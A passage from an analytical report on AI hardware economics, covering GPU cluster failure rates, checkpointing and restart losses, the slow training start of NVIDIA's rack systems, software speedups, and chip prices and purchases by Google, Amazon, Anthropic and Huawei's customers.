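| Beam, GB300 | 6,144 | 6.6 |

The two Blackwell jobs failed about three times as often per server as Meta's most recent job. This is only weak evidence that new machines break down more. Lablup's count includes runs that the operators stopped themselves, and some of Reflection AI's crashes were unrelated to the chips, such as those caused by login credentials that expired during the run. Meta also had years of practice.

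Failure rates can vary even more within a single cluster. On the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused a spike the following summer. Operators choose which runs to write about, so the published failure rates may be lower than usual.

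### How often to save

To avoid starting over after a failure, a training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often reduces the amount of repeated work but adds to the time spent saving.

Suppose that training pauses for s seconds for each save, that there are T seconds between saves, and that failures come every M seconds on average. Saving then takes up s ÷ T of the time. A failure typically happens halfway between two saves, so it wastes T ÷ 2 seconds of work, and this happens once every M seconds. Together:

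> share of time lost = s ÷ T + T ÷ (2 × M)

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

> best interval = √(2 × s × M)
>
> share of time lost at that interval = √(2 × s ÷ M)

This is a classic result by Young and Daly. If each restart of the job takes r seconds, it adds r ÷ M to the share of time lost.

In Meta's Llama 3 run, the mean time between interruptions (M) was 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. If a save takes 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 11,100), or about 471 seconds, and the share of time lost is √(20 ÷ 11,100), or 4.2%. If a save takes a minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the share lost is 10.4%.

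| Time to save | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Total with 10-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% | 29% |

Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went into useful training. By this calculation, pausing for a minute per save would have been too slow to reach that figure, even if restarts took no time. With 10-second pauses, restarts could have averaged at most about 11 minutes.

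Lablup applied the formula to its own cluster, where a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average. In the longest phase of training, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators actually saved every 134 minutes, so by the formula they lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. Loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average, which added about another 1%. These losses were small because the job used only 60 servers and failures were rare.

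The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment. Lablup found that this wasn't quite true, because operators sometimes stopped a run shortly after a save, when little work would be lost.

The top row of the table comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The system copies the training state into ordinary computer memory, and from there to other machines, while the GPUs keep calculating. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method. Saving after every step reduced training speed by less than 1%, while doing so with the standard method reduced it by more than half.

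### Restarting 100,000 GPUs

Because saves take so little time, most of the remaining loss comes from noticing failures and restarting. The share lost to restarts is r ÷ M, which grows quickly with the size of the job because M gets shorter while r gets longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that GPUs took 17 seconds to connect to one another when there were 16,000 of them, and about 200 seconds when there were 98,000.

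One team's training job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training. For 100,000 GPUs, the team estimates a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. If a restart takes the full 10 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

The estimate may be too pessimistic, because a failure every 18 minutes implies nearly three times as many failures per server as in the smaller job. At the smaller job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. With 10-minute restarts, it would still lose about a fifth of its time.

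Salpekar and colleagues reduced the loss with software. They divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, and each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group copies the current model from the others and skips one contribution so that all the groups are in step again.

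On 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which raises the useful share of training time from 44% to 80% at the same estimated failure rate. A test of model quality found no significant loss, but it used only 256 GPUs.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulations of even larger systems. The useful share fell to 40% when 2.4 million chips trained as one unit, but stayed high when the chips were split into several units that trained more independently.

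This research is important for judging new hardware because a peak specification for 100,000 GPUs excludes the effect of failures. Two operators with the same chips could get 44% and 80% of the ideal training time solely because they use different software.

### Finding the faulty machine

Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring recorded tens of thousands of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, accounted for 36% of them. Another 17% were people stopping jobs to change the code or the data, and about 10% were hangs, in which a job stops making progress but gives no error message.

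Hangs are hard to trace because every GPU is waiting for another one. Without special monitoring, the operator may not notice a hang until a timer runs out, which can take 10 to 30 minutes or more. Engineers at ByteDance once spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand.

A failure's symptoms often don't show whether the hardware caused it. In ByteDance's largest jobs, 21 of 26 hangs came from the infrastructure, but 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from users' code.

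The worst faults are silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems, including silent corruption, to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent corruption.

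ByteDance therefore often replaces a whole group of servers instead of finding the faulty one. If its software can narrow a fault down to, say, eight servers, it removes all eight and brings in spares that are already running. Six or seven of the removed servers are usually fine, but in a job with 9,600 GPUs, testing them later wastes less computing time than holding up the whole job. With these methods, up to 97% of the time in a three-month job went into useful training. Wan and colleagues say that removing whole groups is particularly valuable when a cluster with new hardware first goes into use, because diagnostic tools lag behind the chips.

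Some machines slow down instead of failing, and the rest of the job has to wait for them. On the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. Operators often kept suspect servers out by giving them small jobs of their own. A full training run needed 60 servers, which left three spares, and sometimes none of them were healthy. The cluster also restarted failed jobs automatically, but a restart doesn't help if the fault is still there, and training resumed in only 4 of 12 cases.

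### The GB200 NVL72's slow start in training

In August 2025, 17 months after Huang announced the GB200 NVL72, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on it, and that even the most advanced laboratories and cloud companies couldn't. All the leading models completed by then had been trained on H100s, H200s or Google's TPUs.

One reason was the copper backplane, the wiring at the back of the rack that joins the 72 GPUs and gives the rack its main advantage over an eight-GPU server. It still failed too often after long testing in the factory or data centre, and the tools for finding the fault were poor. The software for training on the racks was also immature.

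The delay was shorter for inference. By October 2025, NVIDIA's GB200 had very good results in SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Inference tolerates failures better because a service can run on many separate groups of GPUs, and when one group fails, the others keep working. The same rack can therefore be useful for inference well before it is reliable enough for a training run that lasts weeks.

Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of 2025, and thought the rollout was only slightly slower than those of earlier generations. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that NVIDIA had put a lot of work into fixing the backplane. They expect production of the Rubin racks to ramp up much faster, both because of that work and because the trays that hold Rubin's chips have no internal cables. Rubin's backplane worked well in CoreWeave's July test, but a short test is weak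 evidence of how it will perform over weeks of training.

By November 2026, Reflection AI had published an account of a successful run on the GB300 version of the rack. The run trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. The job had to recover from a failure 103 times, or on average once every 4.7 hours that it had the machines. Power problems took down the whole fleet several times. A bug in NVIDIA's communication software could also leave the job hanging when a network card failed. NVIDIA fixed the bug in a later version.

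The company ran its main job on the best 16 of the 18 servers in each rack, which left 8 of the rack's 72 GPUs as spares. It ran less important work on the spares until it needed them as replacements. If they had stood idle, the cost of each working GPU would have risen by an eighth.

Overall, 77.0% of the time went into useful training. Before the last fifth of the run, engineers adjusted the alarms, changed how often the job saved checkpoints, improved the detection of hardware faults, and restarted the job. The useful share then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

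Part of that rise may come from how Reflection AI counts lost time, which includes 1.7 of the 21.9 days when it used the cluster for something else. If all of those 1.7 days fell before the relaunch, the useful share of the remaining time before the relaunch was already about 81%. The period after the relaunch was also only 3.4 days long. Still, an improvement from 81% to 92% on the same machines would add as much useful computing time as 14% more GPUs.

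The useful share also leaves out the time spent running slowly after a restart. The median job took 9.7 minutes to resume training and another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching that speed. Utilisation was 21% of the 16-bit peak when the job was running steadily, but averaged 18% over all the steps. With both losses counted, the run did about two-thirds of the work it would have done at a steady pace with no interruptions (77% × 18 ÷ 21).

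This run can't be used to measure how much better the new machines are. Each GB300 ran at 18% of its peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or about 405 trillion. Patel and Nishball give a utilisation of 41% for Meta's Llama 3 run, so each H100 also did about 405 trillion. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that chips had become no faster in two years.

But the models were very different. Llama 3 405B uses all its parameters for every token, while Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 5% of its parameters. The GPUs training Beam do much less arithmetic for each parameter they hold and also have to send tokens between the experts. Field records rarely allow a fair comparison between hardware generations, because developers are training different models by the time the new machines are running.

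*SIGMA* (2025) follows a cluster of new AI accelerators from March to July. The longest that any job on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators ran before failing rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July, and the share of accelerators available for work rose from 86.3% to 98.3%. The operators were also improving their own software during those months, so these gains don't show how much the hardware itself improved. Either way, a buyer gets less useful work per paid hour in a new machine's first months than later.

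### Faster software on the same chips

A working machine also gets faster after delivery. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 test, utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, on the same kind of H100s. NVIDIA's engineers had written more efficient programs for the main calculations and reduced the share of each GPU that was busy exchanging data instead of calculating.

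The chip achieved the 34% about a year into its widespread use, so this gain came in its second year. Progress then slowed. On a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, performance improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

The gains can come much faster in inference. NVIDIA says that in the two months after OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, the cost of running it on B200s at about 100 tokens per second per user fell from 11 cents per million tokens to 2 cents. Output per GPU rose from about 6,000 tokens per second to 30,000. NVIDIA's engineers had found better ways to spread the model over several GPUs, served more people at once, and used a new draft model for speculative decoding.

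Only part of this gain appeared in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, where output at that speed had nearly doubled since the model's release. The rest comes from NVIDIA's own measurements, some of which used more simultaneous requests than the benchmark tested at the time.

Patel and colleagues measured smaller but still large gains with DeepSeek R1. The table compares them with the others:

| Chip and task | Period | Gain in speed from software |
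|---|---|---|
| H100, training GPT-3 in 16-bit | 11 months of 2024 | 1.6-fold |
| ByteDance's GPUs, training a conventional model | 3 months | 1.25-fold |
| ByteDance's GPUs, training a mixture-of-experts model | 1 month | 1.58-fold |
| B200, running gpt-oss-120b | 2 months of 2025 | 5-fold |
| B200, running DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2-fold |
| GB200, running DeepSeek R1 | A little over a month | 1.2-fold at maximum output |
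| AMD MI355X, running DeepSeek R1 | Under 2 months | Up to 2-fold |
| H200, running DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | None |

The gains are largest when the chip or the model is new. The H200 is a mature chip and already ran its model well, so there was nothing left to gain. The fivefold improvement on gpt-oss-120b therefore reflects the inefficiency of the first version as much as the quality of the final one, and another fivefold gain two months later is unlikely.

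ByteDance's two jobs show that faster software can matter more than reliability. Its engineers kept improving the training programs while the jobs were running, and the mixture-of-experts job ended up 1.58 times as fast as it began. Eliminating every remaining failure would have gained only a few percent. Installing the improvements interrupted training, but the system can swap in new code within about a minute. An operator who looked only at the share of time spent on useful training might discourage such interruptions and end up with a slower job.

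Because of these software gains, a buyer who measures a new chip in the first month will underestimate it, perhaps severely. A buyer who can improve the software on machines already installed may gain as much as they would from a new generation, without buying one. In NVIDIA's best case, the cost per token fell by more in two months than many generations of hardware would achieve at the same speed.

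### AMD's difficulty with combined methods

The benefit of a chip can depend on software even after other customers have it working well, as with AMD's MI355X. In Patel and colleagues' February 2026 tests with DeepSeek R1, the MI355X did well as long as it used only some of the available methods. On a single server in 8-bit arithmetic, it gave more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's chips when both ran the open-source serving program SGLang. With separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode, it roughly matched the B200, also in 8-bit with SGLang, but NVIDIA's own serving software was still faster.

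On AMD's chips, each of these methods worked fairly well alone, but they gave much less than they should have when engineers combined them with 4-bit arithmetic and experts spread across many chips, as the leading laboratories do. In 4-bit arithmetic, the MI355X with multi-token prediction barely beat a B200 without it. At high speeds per user, separating prefill from decode made the MI355X slower than an ordinary single server, though in theory it should have helped.

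Patel and colleagues blame AMD's low-level programs and communication software, which nobody had tuned for the combination of methods. Neither the chip's specifications nor a benchmark that tests the methods one at a time would reveal this problem.

AMD told them that it would work on the problem after the Chinese New Year holiday, because most of the engineers involved were in China. New software brought the MI355X's large gain on Kimi K2.5 in March, but the chip still couldn't reach 200 tokens per second per user in the later test with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AMD can evidently close a large part of a gap within weeks, but it often has to do so again for the next model, and in the meantime customers pay for hardware they can't fully use.

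### Reusing low-level code

The time a new chip takes to become useful also depends on how closely it resembles the previous one. The fastest AI software relies on kernels, small programs that engineers write for one step of the calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To make full use of a chip, kernels often use instructions that exist only in that generation.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation replaced the instructions that Hopper chips such as the H100 use for these multiplications. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Hopper's fast kernels don't run on Blackwell, so engineers had to write new ones. Ordinary programs could still run, but without the kernels that made the H100 fast.

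Other software was also slow to support the new hardware. During early work on Solar Open's B200 cluster, Triton, a widely used tool for writing kernels, didn't yet support the version of CUDA that the team needed, and some programs failed to compile. When the team went from 16 servers to 60, measured training speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, and it didn't improve until they reorganised how the servers shared the work. At one point, loading the data at the start of a run took more than eight hours. Not all of these problems came from the new chips.

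Rubin is much closer to Blackwell and can run Blackwell's kernels in all the important libraries. By July 2026, before the racks were widely available, NVIDIA had released a first public version of Rubin's software and added support to PyTorch and vLLM, which many AI developers rely on. A company can therefore start using the new racks quickly and improve the software later.

The old kernels don't use some of Rubin's improvements, however, such as its larger on-chip memory and its new way of handling many experts with less overhead. Engineers will still have to tune or rewrite the kernels for top speed, so an early result on Rubin may be respectable but well below what the machine can eventually do.

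Rubin's easier start may not carry over to its successor, Feynman, which has a new design. Ibarra and colleagues expect engineers will have to rewrite many kernels for it, as they did for Blackwell. If they are right, Feynman could have better specifications than Rubin and still take longer to deliver the benefit.

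## What buyers pay and what they choose

The purchase price is usually the largest part of a machine's hourly cost, and the vendor sets that price, so prices help show how much of a technical gain reaches the companies that train and run models. Purchases are also evidence, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a chip has a strong reason to test it on its own work first.

### Performance per dollar since 2023

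The research group Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. After inflation, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI measures a chip's price-performance in bit-operations per second per dollar. It divides the chip's TPP, the score used in the export rules (peak speed times bits per operation), by its price. For an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ÷ $26,000, or about 610 billion. The average for all chips sold rose from about 560 billion in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

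Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Growth between the first and last quarters averaged about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49% a year, because most of the rise came late, so it is a poor estimate of growth in any particular year.

The table shows the main chips in Epoch AI's data. The spending column adds up its four quarterly estimates for 2025.

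| Chip | Peak performance per dollar in 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending in 2025, billions | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | $6.5 | Sale price |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $18.7 | Sale price |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $64.8 | Sale price |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $64.9 | Sale price |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $4.4 | Amazon's cost |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $9.1 | Google's cost |

Epoch AI compares the GB300 with NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. These figures work only if Epoch AI used the GB300's peak performance in 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 would have about 120 times the P100's performance and be about 22 times more cost-effective.

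The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that performance per dollar matters more than the speed of one chip when buyers can link chips into clusters, and that by this measure the better Hopper chips are highly competitive with Blackwell. The comparison depends on the number format. At Epoch AI's prices, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar at its 4-bit peak, but only about 1.4 times in 16-bit arithmetic.

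Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ a lot from the figures in its series, which uses peak specifications and leaves out memory bandwidth, networks and software. In the DeepSeek R1 benchmark, the GB200 produced tokens at a seventh of the H100's cost at an ordinary speed, but its advantage based on peak specifications is only 1.76 times.

Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on the H20 in 2024 and 2025, although it looks like the worst purchase in the table. They did so largely because US export rules kept them from buying better chips legally. But the H20 also cost a little under half as much as an H100 and had 19% more memory bandwidth, so it offered about 2.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar, an advantage for inference.

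### How a vendor's margin absorbs a gain

Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, a gross margin of 75%. Its successor does 2.5 times the work and costs $9,000 to make, so the production cost per unit of work falls by about half. If the vendor keeps its margin at 75%, it charges $36,000, and the price per unit of work also falls by about half. If it charges $75,000 for the same chip, buyers pay as much per unit of work as before, and the vendor's margin rises to 88%.

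Patel and Nishball judged in 2024 that the older A100 was better value for inference than the H100, because the H100's memory bandwidth had improved too little to justify its price. They blamed most of the price increase on NVIDIA's margins. Fierce Electronics' *Blackwell platform puts Nvidia in higher realm for cost and energy* quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H100's gross margin exceeded 85%.

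Epoch AI's prices support Patel and Nishball's judgement that the A100 was better value than the H100. Epoch's own measure, peak performance per dollar, favoured the H100 by about 27% in 2023. The H100's 16-bit peak was about 3.2 times the A100's, which implies a price about 2.5 times as high. But its memory bandwidth was only 1.7 times the A100's, so it offered about a third less bandwidth per dollar. Patel and Nishball also used the A100's lowest price, from the third quarter of 2022, which made the H100 look worse. Companies bought the H100 anyway, because at the time they mainly wanted chips for training, where its higher peak was useful.

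NVIDIA raised its prices less for Blackwell. Patel and Nishball attribute this to competition from AMD, Intel, the cloud companies' own chips and the many H100s already in use. NVIDIA's company-wide gross margin has since stayed nearly constant. It was 74.6% in the autumn quarter of 2024 and 73.4% a year later, according to NVIDIA (2025), and 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to NVIDIA's latest results. This means prices have risen about as fast as production costs, so buyers have received much of the recent efficiency gain. But NVIDIA still keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, before research and other operating expenses.

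Those margins explain most of the TPU v6e's lead in the table. The v6e has a 16-bit peak of 918 trillion operations per second, slightly below the H100's. Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs Google about $4,100, compared with the $26,000 that other companies paid for an H100. Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners' costs and margins, but not NVIDIA's. Epoch AI points out that the comparison favors both companies' chips, since an outside buyer would probably pay more for them.

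If Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 75%, the price would be four times the cost, and the chip's score would fall from 5.88 to about 1.5, below the GB200's 1.76. So the v6e is a very good deal for Google, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better designed than the GB200.

Suppliers can also capture a gain by raising prices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that NVIDIA's largest customers will pay over 15% more for servers from early 2027 because memory has become more expensive. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a 15% price increase would cancel about four months of that growth. Shilov (2026) also says in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

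### Old chips that became more expensive

Rents for older AI chips rose in 2026, although the arrival of better chips should have lowered them. Token prices were falling at the same time. On NVIDIA's November earnings call, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. The rent for a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, according to Eastmoney's Chinese report on the call, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

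The cloud company Nebius raised its rental prices twice in a few months. *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, a report by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the prices from October 1, taken from a screenshot that circulated online.

| Chip | Old rent per hour | New rent per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

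SemiAnalysis estimated in July that a B300 cost a large cloud company $2.26 per hour to own, and an H100 $1.17. Nebius's new rents are about four times those figures. Nebius's own costs are probably higher than a large cloud company's, so the ratio overstates its profit. A customer who rents at these prices pays several times the cost per token for owners in SemiAnalysis's benchmark.

The H100's rent also shows how severe the shortage is. In the DeepSeek R1 test, a GB200 did about 11 times as much work as an H100 at 54 tokens per second per user. If GB200s were readily available, nobody doing that work would pay more than about an eleventh of a GB200's rent for an H100. But an H100 rents for almost half as much as a B300. Hopper chips may be worth relatively more for other work, such as training smaller models, but customers are also renting them because they can't get enough newer chips.

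### Google's TPUs

Google started its TPU project to save money. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double their computing capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) describes the resulting chip. Google aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and it designed and deployed the chip in 15 months.

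The first TPU ran trained models but couldn't train them. On Google's own programs, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU and a CPU of its time, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in for total cost, which Google didn't publish. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six programs they tested, and they calculated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed. The chip was still well worth building, because Google knew which programs would run on it and had enough of that work to spread the design cost over.

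Other companies could rent later TPUs through Google's cloud, but the very large outside orders came in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, according to Sina's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). Anthropic cited price-performance, efficiency and its experience with TPUs. Two months later, Broadcom, which helps Google design and make the chips, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for finished TPU racks and disclosed another order for $11 billion.

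Anthropic had already trained and served models on TPUs, so its choice is better evidence than a new customer's first order would be. Shan and colleagues reported that the TPU did more work per dollar than the GB300 on AgentX, which supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA disputes that any rival is cheaper. Mujtaba quotes Huang in *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* as saying that no company can demonstrate a better ratio of performance to TCO. The AgentX result contradicts his claim for at least one model.

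Besides the cheapest chip, Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs, and in July 2026 it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). A company would have little reason to support four kinds of software if one chip were best for everything and available in any quantity. Buying from several suppliers gets Anthropic more chips sooner and a stronger negotiating position.

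### Amazon's Trainium

Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's 16-bit peak performance and nearly 90% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's figures imply that each chip costs Amazon around $4,000, which is excellent value for work limited by bandwidth. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that this was why the chip suited Anthropic, which was expanding its use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that includes a lot of inference.

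Anthropic is the best-known user of Trainium2. In October 2025, Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and said that Claude would run on more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's data include $5.7 billion of Trainium2 spending for 2024 and 2025, or about 1.4 million chips at $4,000 each. In the same data, Trainium2 accounted for about 2% of spending on AI chips in 2025 and almost 5% of the peak performance bought.

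Smaller customers were less satisfied. According to an internal Amazon document from July 2025, which Business Insider reported on that November, the AI company Cohere had found that Trainium1 and Trainium2 both performed worse than the H100, and had trouble with limited access and service interruptions. Stability AI, which makes image models, had found Trainium2 less competitive in speed and cost because of its delays.

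Both accounts can be accurate. Anthropic worked closely with Amazon to develop Trainium and has engineers who write low-level code for it, an effort it can spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. A start-up that rents a few dozen chips needs software that already works, and most AI software appears first on NVIDIA's chips. A low price per chip is worth less to a customer who has to spend months adapting a model to the chip.

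Amazon also still buys from NVIDIA. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums* describes two Blackwell services that Amazon rents out, one with GB200 racks and one with air-cooled B200 servers. Trainium has since become more competitive, with Trainium3 delivering more performance per dollar than the GB300.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's customers in China have had a more limited choice, since US rules keep them from buying NVIDIA's best systems. In 2025 Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in one scale-up domain. Each chip has less than a third of a GB200's 16-bit peak, so Huawei uses more than five times as many of them. They fill 16 cabinets, too far apart for copper cables, and need 6,912 optical modules to connect them. SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025:

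| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit peak, trillions of operations per second | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

CloudMatrix therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power per operation, but its electricity still costs less than the hardware. The Financial Times put the price of one system at about $8.2 million. Spread over five years, that is $187 per hour, compared with $45 per hour for electricity at 559 kilowatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

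At that price, CloudMatrix's 16-bit peak performance per dollar is about a fifth lower than that of a GB200 rack at $3.9 million. For a Chinese buyer, however, the H20 was the more relevant alternative. By Epoch AI's peak measure, CloudMatrix offers about three times the H20's performance per dollar, even though its price covers the whole system and the H20's covers only the chip. The H20's advantages were NVIDIA's software and plenty of memory bandwidth.

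Sales grew quickly. The Financial Times counted more than ten systems sold by April 2025, and in September Huawei said it had delivered over 300 to more than 20 customers. That would be about 115,000 accelerators.

The evidence that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 can serve large models is reasonably good. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), engineers from Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek R1 in 8-bit arithmetic. Each accelerator generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user received at least 20 per second, and 538 when each received about 67. These are the vendor's and a partner's own tests, and the paper doesn't give a cost per token.

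Ascend chips have a weaker record in training. Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them and reported 30% utilisation. That is a respectable result for such a model, but Huawei's own engineers did the work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to NVIDIA's chips for training while using Ascend for inference. The first GB200 racks were also usable for inference before they were ready for long training runs.

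CloudMatrix sales are weak evidence that Huawei's design is cheaper or better, because export rules removed the main competitors. They are stronger evidence that a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if its customers can supply the power and accept the software.

### Loans, guarantees and discounts

The largest orders are also hard to interpret, because vendors often help pay for them. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, and Anthropic disclosed in a filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before Project Rainier opened. NVIDIA has promised to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity.

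A company financed by a chip vendor may choose that vendor's chips even if another machine would do the work more cheaply. But Broadcom will get its money back only if Anthropic earns enough from the chips, so making the loan would be unwise if Broadcom expected them to work badly.

Financing can also hide a price cut. Kress says that NVIDIA charges all its customers the same price. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that NVIDIA was investing in the leading AI laboratories instead of lowering its prices, and that the threat of switching to TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its NVIDIA chips, even though OpenAI hadn't installed any TPUs. If that is right, some of the biggest buyers effectively pay less than the prices in Epoch AI's series.

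Announced volumes are also promises about the future. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so the contracts equal about 45 years of spending at that rate. Anthropic is betting on enormous growth, and many of the chips covered by the contracts don't exist yet. Most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A benchmark of cost per token for live users would therefore have applied to only a minority of that spending.

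### Vera Rubin's first $20 billion

NVIDIA began shipping the Vera Rubin NVL72 in volume in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The system brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, about 19% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, and had the fastest start of any NVIDIA product. In August, the company had forecast $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Blackwood (2026) reports in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius.

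NVIDIA did not give the number of racks or their average price. If a rack costs between $4 million and $8 million, $20 billion would buy 2,500 to 5,000 racks, or 180,000 to 360,000 GPUs.

These sales mostly measure how many racks NVIDIA and its suppliers could build. Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). On December 1, she said that demand still exceeded supply. With supply this short, NVIDIA could probably have sold nearly as many racks if Rubin had been only slightly better than the GB300. Many buyers must also have ordered before September, when MLPerf published its first Rubin results. The quick start shows, however, that Rubin avoided a long production delay. To secure future supply, NVIDIA raised its purchase commitments from $279 billion to $390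 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory.

Buyers also have to get the equipment installed and running after a sale. Before shipping, NVIDIA checks whether the customer's building can take the equipment and whether the project is financed. Kress said on the November call that large cloud companies got Rubin racks running in about a month, compared with two months for the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. NVIDIA is also trying to move more assembly and testing into factories, and predicts that installation at a fully prepared site could fall from six months to as little as 14 days.

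Kress estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre brings in nearly $50 billion a year, so opening it a quarter earlier could add more than $10 billion in revenue. Kress's company sells the equipment, and the estimate depends on rents staying high. But even at half that revenue, a month's delay would lose the operator about $2 billion in revenue, so a buyer may reasonably choose the machine it can get running first over one that does more work per dollar.

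## Systems announced as breakthroughs that were not widely adopted

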